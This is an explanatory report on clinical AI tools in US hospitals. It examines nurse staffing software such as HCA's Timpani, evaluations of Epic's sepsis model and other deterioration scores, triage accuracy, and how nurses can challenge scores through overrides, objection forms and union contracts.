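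HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure the program's effects. The company is right that the comments cannot show how common the problems are, as the researchers acknowledge. But even one accurate account would show that a hospital had been unable to correct a dangerous schedule in time. HCA has the records that could confirm or refute the intensive care case.

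National Nurses United has asked HCA for information about the technology and says the company refused. In its press release *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026), the union also objects to Palantir's contracts with immigration authorities and the military. These objections are unrelated to whether Timpani schedules enough nurses, and they give the union a reason to oppose the program even if its schedules are good.

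Contract talks give both sides another reason to care how the public sees the program. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that 18 of the 20 HCA facilities where the union represents nurses were beginning negotiations as nurses prepared to protest in Tampa on December 2. The union demanded that HCA stop using Timpani altogether.

At the protest, the union cited a survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani. According to WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026), the survey showed that the software made understaffed shifts and unsuitable mixes of skills more likely. An opinion survey can show that nurses believe this, but confirming it requires staffing data from before and after hospitals adopted Timpani. The sample is also small compared with the more than 10,000 HCA nurses the union represents and HCA's total of about 100,000 nurses.

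Amanda Hollingshead, who works in an HCA emergency department in Sarasota, said that her department now starts with fewer staff and that agency nurses pick up partial shifts at quiet times, which leaves gaps when many patients arrive at once. She said this has led to longer waits and delays in laboratory tests, medications and assessments. Comparing the department's arrival times with its rosters would show whether staffing fits the busy hours worse than it did before Timpani. Palantir has previously called the union's claims baseless and said that its software gets patients into beds faster and prevents deaths. It has also said that its customers are responsible for their own data, policies and decisions.

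HCA is well placed to test the main allegation because it introduced Timpani at different hospitals at different times. It could compare nursing hours per patient before and after each hospital switched, and use hospitals that had not yet switched to account for other changes, such as a wider shortage of nurses. The comparison should include nurses' experience levels and late changes to the schedule, since a shift that looks adequately staffed a month ahead may be short of nurses on the day.

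HCA may no longer have all the data for such a test. Bot Mutiny reports that Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued in July 2026, alleging that the company fired her for raising concerns about Timpani. She says HCA routinely deleted the data Timpani uses to build schedules, and that this prevented anyone from auditing the program. HCA had not formally answered in court when Wired published its article. If HCA did delete the data, payroll records could still show who worked, but the company might be unable to reconstruct why the program had scheduled them.

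### The union's 2024 survey

The most widely available figures on how nurses view acuity software come from a survey NNU conducted between January 18 and March 4, 2024. More than 2,300 of the union's registered nurses responded. The results are more than two years old, and each percentage applies to a different group.

| Group | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Employer uses algorithms to determine acuity from EHR data | 50% |
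| Nurses with such employers | Their own assessments do not match the computed acuity | 69% |
| Nurses where devices capture images or sound, for example to score pain or assess wounds | Cannot change the software's assessments | 29% |
| Nurses where software predicts outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge | Cannot modify the scores | 40% |

The 69 percent is about 800 nurses, or roughly a third of everyone who responded. Hwang gives the 29 percent directly after the acuity results, as the share who could not override the system, but National Nurses United's press release ties it to facilities that use image and sound devices. Neither the 29 percent nor the 40 percent measures how many nurses are unable to override a workload score.

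The answer "do not match" also doesn't show the direction or size of the disagreement. A nurse who thinks the score is slightly too high once a month could give the same answer as one who finds it far too low every day. The union interprets the mismatches as underestimates. The New York intensive care study by Chen and colleagues supports that interpretation, but only for one unit and one product.

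The respondents belonged to a union that was campaigning against hospital AI. When the union published the results, it called for an immediate pause in introducing the technology. Members who distrusted the software may have been more likely to answer. The press release gives neither a response rate nor the number of respondents at each hospital, so many of the answers could describe the same few installations. The survey is good evidence that many union nurses disagreed with their acuity tools, but the percentages may not apply to American nurses in general.

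Black Book Research, a commercial firm, surveyed 202 nurses about AI in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that 59 percent used AI staffing and acuity algorithms and that 38 percent felt safe overriding AI. The question about overriding covered AI in general, not just these algorithms. A nurse who feels unsafe overriding AI may still be able to do it, but avoid it because she expects to have to justify herself to a manager.

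Even if the firm had drawn its sample at random, the 38 percent would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The reported results also omit how often acuity scores were too low. They do show that 52 percent of the nurses had changed when they documented care, or the order in which they gave it, to avoid negative flags from software. If nurses adjust their charting for one program, a workload tool that reads the same entries could give a less accurate score.

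### Injuries, regulators' findings and court rulings

The union's statements and the press coverage of the three disputes contain allegations of harm, but they do not link any of the tools to a documented patient injury, a regulator's finding or a court ruling. The closest they come is nurses' accounts of delayed care, such as Retzloff's and Hollingshead's. Barker told Wired that workplace injuries rose at the Missouri psychiatric center in Timpani's first year, but Bot Mutiny's summary gives no numbers and does not attribute any injury to a particular schedule.

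Patients may have been hurt even though no case has been documented. When a patient falls on a short-staffed shift, the incident report may record the fall and the number of nurses present, but not the score or forecast behind that number. To prove that an error in the tool contributed to the fall, the hospital would need to keep the tool's output and work out how many nurses it would have scheduled without the error.

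Two formal disputes at HCA could still produce rulings. The union at the Missouri center, which represents about 500 nurses, has filed a grievance over whether HCA sufficiently honors nurses' scheduling preferences, and it is likely to go to arbitration. Russell's pending lawsuit concerns why the company fired Russell. Both disputes could be resolved without a decision on whether Timpani schedules enough nurses for the patients.

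## Early warning and triage scores that miss sick patients

The nurses at Kaiser, Keck and HCA object mainly to how many nurses work a shift. Early warning and triage scores influence which patient nurses and doctors see next, so underestimating how sick someone is usually affects one patient, who gets fewer checks or waits longer for a doctor. Researchers can measure these errors more easily than errors in a workload score because they can look up whether the patient later died, moved to intensive care or developed sepsis.

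### How an early warning score works

An early warning score estimates a patient's risk over a set period, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), the predecessor of NEWS2, uses a few vital signs. Epic's Deterioration Index uses data from the electronic health record and recalculates every 15 minutes. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* reports that Epic trained the index to predict death, transfer to intensive care or resuscitation, but had not made the details of its structure or training public.

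The prediction window is the period after an alert within which the predicted event must happen for the alert to count as correct. If a patient triggers an alert on Monday morning and moves to intensive care on Wednesday night, the alert counts as correct with a 72-hour window but as a false alarm with a 24-hour window.

The threshold determines how many sick patients the score misses and how many false alarms it causes. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) calculated NEWS for 362,926 adult hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System. In 16,693 of them, the patient deteriorated, meaning they died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The table shows the results per 1,000 stays, of which 46 involved a deterioration.

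| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Alert at 5 or more | Alert at 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 318 | 142 |
| Deteriorations caught | 39 | 31 |
| Deteriorations missed | 7 | 15 |
| False alarms | 279 | 111 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 avoids 168 false alarms but misses eight more patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work each alert creates. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on a Kaiser rapid response team, told Hwang that he could spend close to an hour following up on false alerts. If every false alarm took an hour, the lower threshold would require about 21 hours of work for each extra patient it caught. If a bedside nurse could settle most of them in two minutes, it would take less than an hour per extra patient.

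When a nurse responds to an alert and prevents a patient from deteriorating, the alert counts as a false alarm. This may have happened at four of the Yale campuses, where rapid response nurses received mobile alerts during the study.

### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection and contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Its early symptoms are vague, and prompt treatment saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to want an early warning. Epic released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

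Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model's AUROC was 0.63, "substantially worse" than Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model triggered alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18 percent. Only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis (1,709).

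Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup, without the tuning a hospital does before using the model. It said the threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would cause fewer false alarms for attending physicians and nurses. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than the 67 percent of sepsis patients it missed in the study. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

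Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so finding them could have saved lives. Staff would have had to assess about 38 patients with alerts to find each one.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay but not the hour it began, so billing codes alone can't show whether an alert came early enough to help.

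Hwang's union magazine article repeats the 67 percent figure but wrongly attributes it to a paper published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2023. The figure comes from the Michigan study, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Hwang also quotes researchers as saying that the model appears to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis". That quotation is from the 2023 paper, as TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* shows.

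The 2023 paper, which covered five hospitals in one health system, reported far fewer misses. At thresholds of 8 to 10, between 14.8 and 21.5 percent of patients with confirmed sepsis never reached the threshold. Timing probably explains most of the difference, because the Michigan team counted only scores from before sepsis began. In the 2023 study, clinicians had typically acted 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold. The union's figure therefore fairly describes how often the first version failed to give advance warning at one hospital and one threshold, but not how often the model failed to detect sepsis at all.

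Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, told Hwang that she had sent patients to intensive care without the sepsis alert going off. Her patients may be especially hard for the model to score. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more cancer patients, more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses.

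### Whether alerts come before clinicians suspect sepsis

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture at 2 p.m., then antibiotics at 3 p.m. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score jumps at 3:15. The patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 4 p.m. An ordinary evaluation would credit the model with a warning 45 minutes early, although the doctor had already suspected sepsis for more than an hour when the score jumped.

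Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the first model's accuracy came from cases like this. They analyzed 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9 percent of which involved sepsis. They excluded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, treating any such order as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

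| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Patients with alerts who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, patients with alerts were about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital, so the alerts gave clinicians no useful information when they most needed it. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suggested in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data unintentionally captured clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

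Another possible explanation is that the chart contains fewer results early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no current orders. When they excluded the later scores, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The lack of early data therefore explains much of the decline, but Epic's model also seems to have depended on clinicians' orders.

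The formal definition of sepsis is a late marker. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose when they would start antibiotics. Their chosen time averaged seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition that many developers use to train their models. A model could therefore predict several hours ahead that a patient will meet the definition and still be later than a good clinician. Real clinicians may be slower than those in the study, because spotting the same patient on a busy ward is harder than reading a case description.

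### The second version of Epic's sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that uses decision trees and that each hospital can tune on its own patients. Three recent evaluations found it considerably better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it without local tuning at the Tufts hospitals, where clinicians also did not see the scores.

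| Evaluation | AUROC | Sensitivity | Patients with alerts who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60%, fixed for comparison | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 82% at a threshold of 9 | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 62% at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% |

At the four health systems, the first version had an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also did better before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. When it identified a patient with sepsis, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians placed an order suggesting they suspected it. These hospitals were already using the alerts, though, which may have prompted some of the orders and made the model look more accurate than it was.

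Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the scores hidden. They report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognized sepsis, but their main analysis dated Sepsis-3 from the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so excluding scores after those orders could hardly change the result. When they excluded scores after the first lactate test, the most common first order in the study by Kamran and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The mix of patients may also have changed, since another measure of accuracy improved at the same time. Even 0.75 is much better than the first version's 0.47, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

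The new version still misses many patients. It needs a complete blood count to produce a reliable score during a patient's first hour, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour before having a blood count result. This excluded 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 percent. But clinicians may not have needed an alert to recognize sepsis in patients who met the definition so soon after arriving.

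The Sepsis-3 definition also leaves out some of the patients a hospital would most want to find, because it requires clinicians to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If a patient has sepsis and nobody treats it, the evaluation counts the patient as not having sepsis and a low score as correct.

At Tufts, the model missed sepsis most often in younger patients. It identified 67 percent of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35 percent in those under 34. The younger group had 54 cases, so the estimate is rough. A single threshold may be too high for younger patients, who are less likely to develop sepsis and tend to get lower scores. Results at Tufts were similar across racial groups. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

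The right threshold also varies between hospitals. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, while Emory needed 37. Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

False alarms remain common, and their number depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle and colleagues first counted each hospital stay once and found six false alerts for every correct one. When they instead checked the scores hour by hour for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every correct one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Counting by stay measures whether the model ever identified the right patients, but the hourly results are closer to the experience of a nurse deciding how to respond to an alert.

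Hospitals often mute alerts for several hours to reduce interruptions. Wong and colleagues recommend this and found that an eight-hour mute would substantially reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the hourly AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Muting after an early false alarm can block a later alert that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis.

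The weaknesses of the first version still matter because many hospitals have kept it. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found that its sepsis model improved outcomes (*AI enters the exam room*). Dutta and colleagues identify only one study with a possible improvement, which found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model's first version. The study compared patients before and after the change and used billing codes to identify sepsis. If staff became more aware of sepsis and diagnosed more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would have fallen even if the alerts had saved nobody.

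### Epic's Deterioration Index against other scores

Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's Deterioration Index to detect decline from any cause, not just sepsis, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. Edelson and colleagues used the Yale hospital stays to compare it with five other scores. Two of these, eCART and the Rothman Index, are also proprietary. NEWS, NEWS2 and the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) are public and simple enough to calculate by hand. The table shows the results at the higher of the study's two alert thresholds.

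| Score | AUROC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours |

At this threshold, Epic's index missed almost half of the patients who deteriorated, partly because it triggered alerts for fewer patients than NEWS. The comparison is fairer at the lower threshold, where both scores triggered alerts in about a third of stays. Epic's index flagged 6,170 more patients than NEWS at that threshold but caught 370 fewer deteriorations. The difference is small, but it favors NEWS, which is free and which any nurse can check.

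eCART's results show that machine learning can improve on NEWS. At the lower threshold it caught almost as many deteriorations, 83.8 percent compared with 84.2 percent, while triggering alerts for 41,540 fewer patients.

The researchers have a stake in eCART. Edelson, Churpek and Carey helped develop it (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*), and the comparison's listed affiliations include AgileMD, which sells it. Epic's index competes with it. These ties are a reason to want an independent replication, especially of eCART's lead, but the researchers had no such stake in NEWS, whose scoring rules are public.

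Predicting deterioration more accurately may not improve care. A systematic review cited in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* found only one trial that had randomly assigned individual patients to care with or without an early warning score. In that trial, the score made no significant difference to transfers to intensive care.

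### CONCERN and nurses' charting

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before monitors detect it. UC Davis Health spent about a year testing BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks temperature, heart rate and breathing, and decided not to adopt it because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe told Scientific American that nurses had been identifying the sickest patients much faster. Mitchell told Hwang that he finds such patients by asking other nurses if they have any concerns.

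The CONCERN early warning system is designed to detect nurses' concerns about a patient from their charting. A worried nurse takes measurements more often and at unusual hours, and may add comments. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, other staff rarely read these comments, even though a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene before vital signs change. CONCERN uses machine learning to turn charting patterns into an hourly rating of green, yellow or red.

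CONCERN and Epic's first sepsis model both pick up signs that a clinician is worried. This was a weakness in the sepsis model, which often flagged patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. It can be useful in CONCERN, since a doctor who is elsewhere may not know that a nurse has checked the same patient four times since midnight.

The system's developers tested it in a randomized trial of nearly 60,000 patients at two East Coast health systems. The protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes a cluster-randomized design, which assigns whole groups of patients to the system or to usual care. This design suits a tool that changes how a team works, because nurses and doctors cannot easily ignore an alert for one patient and use it for the next. But patients in the same group share staff and routines, so the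 trial provides less information than one that randomized the same number of patients individually.

*How AI Uses Nurses’ Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals* (Casey, 2025) reports that the risk of death was 35.6 percent lower with CONCERN than with usual care, hospital stays were 11.2 percent shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5 percent lower. Unanticipated transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9 percent. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025.

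The reduction in deaths is relative, so if 20 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, it would save about seven of them. That would still be a large benefit for software that uses entries nurses already make. A randomized trial is also much stronger evidence than the before-and-after study of Epic's sepsis alerts.

Casey's article comes from the University of Colorado, where one of the developers works, and some of its claims need careful reading. It reports a 12 percent increase in the number of patients who left the hospital alive, which is impossible in a hospital where 98 percent of patients already survive. The figure more likely describes how quickly patients went home alive, which would fit the shorter stays. The article also reports that CONCERN predicted deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than usual methods, but that is a maximum and does not show how much warning staff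 typically had.

The increase in transfers to intensive care is harder to interpret. Casey presents it as a sign that staff acted sooner, which is plausible because deaths fell, but the protocol listed unanticipated transfers among the negative outcomes that CONCERN was meant to reduce.

The trial excluded oncology and transplant units, so the results may not apply to them. CONCERN could also work less well where nurses are short of time. If a worried nurse is too busy to take extra measurements, or charts them hours later, the software has no data reflecting her concern. An understaffed ward could then have more green ratings than its patients' condition justifies.

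### Triage and the Emergency Severity Index

Many American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Level 1 is for patients who need immediate lifesaving treatment. Level 2 is for patients who could be in danger if they wait, are newly confused, or are in severe pain or distress. For everyone else, the triage nurse estimates how many kinds of resources the patient will need, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids. Patients who need two or more are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. Before settling on level 3, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs and considers level 2 if they are dangerously abnormal.

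A patient in the early stages of sepsis can easily end up at level 3. He has a fever and a slightly fast pulse, talks normally, and needs blood tests and fluids. In a crowded department he may wait for hours.

To measure undertriage, researchers have to decide afterwards which level the patient should have had. They can ask experts to review the triage notes, which judges the nurse on what she could have known, but the experts may disagree. Or they can check whether the patient later died, needed emergency surgery or went to intensive care. This method is more objective, but researchers who use it also count errors when nobody could have foreseen that the patient would deteriorate.

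The undertriage rate also depends on which patients are in the denominator. Suppose 10,000 patients arrive, 500 are critically ill, and nurses assign 100 of them to levels 3 to 5. Undertriage is then 1 percent of all arrivals but 20 percent of the critically ill, so a hospital that reports only the first figure can make a serious problem look minor.

The results from Mass General Brigham show how sepsis cases were spread across the triage levels.

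| Triage level | Visits | Visits with sepsis | AUROC of Epic's sepsis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (immediate) | 1,245 | 227 (18.2%) | 0.74 |
| 2 (emergent) | 53,647 | 2,674 (5.0%) | 0.86 |
| 3 (urgent) | 96,182 | 1,738 (1.8%) | 0.88 |
| 4 (less urgent) | 25,534 | 30 (0.1%) | 0.95 |

Of the 4,669 sepsis cases in the table, 1,768 (38 percent) were at levels 3 and 4, so a level 3 assignment is weak evidence against sepsis. The 38 percent is not an undertriage rate, because Dutta and colleagues did not assess whether the levels were correct and some patients developed sepsis after triage. The model ranked level 3 patients fairly well, so it could help staff decide whom to reassess in the waiting room. But with sepsis in fewer than 2 percent of these visits, most of its alerts would be false.

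Machine-learning triage aids such as TriageGO and KATE suggest a triage level or flag the nurse's choice as possibly wrong. An aid trained on the levels nurses chose will repeat their mistakes, including any tendency to take some patients' symptoms less seriously. Training on later outcomes reduces this problem but does not remove it. If a hospital wrongly sends a patient home and the patient dies elsewhere, the hospital's records would show an uneventful visit.

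An aid can also reduce undertriage overall while increasing it for a smaller group, so a useful evaluation reports misses separately by race, age and language. Language matters most for software that reads the triage note. If a patient cannot describe his chest pain in English and no interpreter is available, staff may write only that he feels unwell.

Language models can read the free text in doctors' and nurses' notes. Dutta and colleagues suggest that sepsis models could improve by using language models to find signs such as confusion or a suspicion of infection in those notes. But if a note records a suspicion of infection, somebody has already recognized the possibility. To show that a language model adds anything, evaluators would have to exclude notes written after somebody first suspected infection, as Kamran and colleagues did with orders.

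### When staff treat a low score as reassurance

Missing a sick patient causes harm when the low score leads staff to check him less often, turn down a request for a senior review or leave him in the waiting room. If the nurse still checks him as she would have without a score, the miss leaves him no worse off. Edelson and colleagues warn that a tool that fails to recognize deterioration can give staff a false sense of security, and Mitchell used the same phrase about the alerts at Kaiser. The studies by Dutta and colleagues and by Tuttle and colleagues could not measure this effect on staff because staff never saw the scores.

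A common statistic, the share of patients without an alert who do not develop sepsis, makes low scores look more reassuring than they are. At Tufts this share was 98.5 percent, but 96.7 percent of all patients did not develop sepsis. Patients without an alert therefore had a 1.5 percent risk, compared with 3.3 percent for all patients. That difference is useful, but almost half of the risk remains. With the first version at Michigan, the risk was 5.4 percent without an alert and 6.6 percent overall, so the lack of an alert gave nurses there almost no reason to feel reassured.

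Late charting can also lower these scores. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model counted a patient as breathing room air when the oxygen field was empty. If a nurse had started a breathless patient on oxygen but not yet charted it, the model would score the patient as needing none.

Even a complete chart omits some information about a patient's condition. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of racial bias in the care-management algorithm, told Scientific American that models lack important information such as how a patient walks or answers questions. A nurse who is worried about a patient with a low score may be responding to something the score does not include.

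## How bedside staff can challenge a score

When a nurse thinks a score is too low, the patient needs help on this shift, and the tool needs to be corrected so that the error doesn't happen again. A charge nurse or doctor can often help the patient within minutes. Correcting the tool can take months because the complaint first has to reach someone who can change the software.

In an invented case, a nurse works the night shift on the 20-patient unit from the earlier staffing example. One of her patients is having continuous bladder irrigation and needs 3.6 hours of nursing, but the tool allows 2.4. It has made the same error with five other patients, so the unit has four nurses instead of five.

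### Correcting the chart or overriding the score

The nurse first checks whether the chart is complete. If nobody has recorded the irrigation, she can add it, and the score may rise at the next update. At Northern Light Health, the software imports charting every four hours, so a nurse there could wait a third of a 12-hour shift for that update. If the irrigation is already in the chart and the tool gives no points for it, more charting will not help.

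Correcting one patient's score may not add a nurse to the unit. The correction raises the unit's total from 48 to 49.2 hours, or from 4.0 to 4.1 nurses. A hospital that rounds up would add a fifth nurse. A hospital that rounds to the nearest whole number would add one only after staff corrected five of the six scores, and each nurse may know about only one or two of them.

An override is a clinician's recorded decision to replace or disregard the tool's output. A useful override field keeps the original score and records the new level and a reason. An analyst can identify which rule to check from a reason such as "irrigation not counted", but not from "clinical judgment". Choosing from a fixed list is quicker and makes the reasons easier to count, but the list needs a free-text option for unexpected problems.

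The override also has to reach the staffing calculation. If the unit's screen shows the new level but the staffing office still uses the old one, the override won't change the number of staff.

*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of how nurses can use AI safely at the bedside, recommends that hospitals track overrides and near misses. If nurses raised the score for 30 of the last 40 irrigation patients and lowered it for none, the rule for irrigation would be the obvious one to check. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because nurses may agree with the scores, lack time to change them or have learned that changing them makes no difference.

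### Asking the charge nurse for help

The charge nurse can move patients between nurses, take a patient herself or ask the staffing office for someone from another unit. Moving patients makes the work fairer, but the hypothetical unit is still 7.2 hours short. The staffing office may have nobody to send, or may refuse because the computed score shows that four nurses are enough. The nurse's request is stronger if she describes the work, such as a catheter check every 15 minutes until morning, than if she only disputes the score.

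A charge nurse may also follow the software over a bedside nurse's objection. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. After a sepsis alert, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. He saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys could not handle the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused.

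A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding much fluid. The hospital would not discuss the case but said AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. In Hart's account, his judgment prevailed because he was willing to refuse an instruction and a doctor happened to overhear.

### Rapid response calls

A nurse who fears that a patient is deteriorating can call the hospital's rapid response team, which usually includes a nurse or doctor with intensive care experience. Many hospitals allow staff to call on the basis of worry alone, even when the patient's vital signs and early warning score don't reach the alert threshold, and no one has to correct the score first.

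A nurse may still hesitate to call about a patient with a reassuring score, especially if colleagues have criticized her for earlier calls that turned out to be unnecessary. The team may also be busy. Mitchell, the Kaiser nurse on a rapid response team, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He told Scientific American that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser said it tests its monitoring tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

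A rapid response call does little about a low workload score, because the team stabilizes the patient or arranges a transfer and then leaves the unit with the same number of nurses.

### Objection forms and incident reports

If no help comes, the nurse can refuse the assignment or accept it under protest. Refusing may lead to discipline and can leave patients without a nurse, so nurses often accept and fill in an "assignment despite objection" form. The form records that the nurse told a supervisor the assignment was unsafe but accepted it. It usually also records how many patients the nurse had, what they needed, which staff were missing and how the supervisor responded.

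Filing the form creates dated evidence but does not add a nurse to the shift. In many unionized hospitals, copies go to a professional practice committee, where nurses look for patterns and raise them with management. Unless the nurse writes down the score and explains what it left out, the committee will learn that the shift was short-staffed but not that the tool contributed.

Incident reports go to managers and patient safety staff. They cover harm to patients and near misses, which are errors that could have caused harm but did not. A nurse who is delayed with another patient, then finds an irrigation catheter blocked by a clot and clears it in time, has had a near miss. However, the reporting system may have no category for a faulty workload score. If she files the report under catheter problems, the reviewer may recommend more training in catheter care and never look at the software.

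Both documents take time to complete, so staff on the shifts with the worst shortages may file the fewest. A manager who counts them could then conclude that those shifts went well.

### Getting the report to someone who can change the tool

When bedside staff challenge a score, their report has to reach an analyst who can see the scoring rules. The analyst needs to know when the problem occurred, what score was on the screen and which chart entries existed then. If the hospital stores only the latest score, one from 2 a.m. may be gone by the time anybody looks. With these details, the analyst can try to reproduce the problem. For example, if staff report that the score doesn't count bladder irrigation, the analyst can enter it for an invented patient in a test copy of the EHR and see whether the score rises.

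A hospital can change a rule it wrote itself, but if the vendor wrote the rule, the hospital may have to ask for a change or maintain its own version through later upgrades. Other hospitals with the same tool may never hear about the problem. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023), Bonnie Castillo, then executive director of National Nurses United, told US senators that health care AI companies impose gag clauses that stop users from discussing product faults publicly. She asked Congress to ban such clauses but did not identify a contract that contained one.

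The nurse should also hear what happened to her report, or she has little reason to file another. *NAIL-G*, a proposed framework for nurses' use of AI, suggests measuring the number of AI-related incident and near-miss reports per quarter and the time to mitigation. The time to mitigation is easier to interpret. More reports could mean that the software has gotten worse or that nurses have become more willing to report, but a report that nobody has acted on after six months is clearly a failure.

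Little research has examined whether these ways of challenging a score work. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of software that is more autonomous than a typical acuity tool, found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

### What union contracts add

A union contract can require a hospital to consult nurses before it introduces a tool. At UC Davis Health, Beebe used such a clause to request a meeting about BioButton, the chest sensor, before the hospital started using it. Nurses asked how well it would work on different body types and how quickly they had to answer its alerts, and she says the managers had few clear answers. The managers said it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Beebe objected that the early signs are slurred speech and difficulty waking the patient, which the sensor did not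 measure.

The contract let nurses raise their objections early but not block the tool. The meeting did not stop the pilot, though the hospital dropped the device about a year later.

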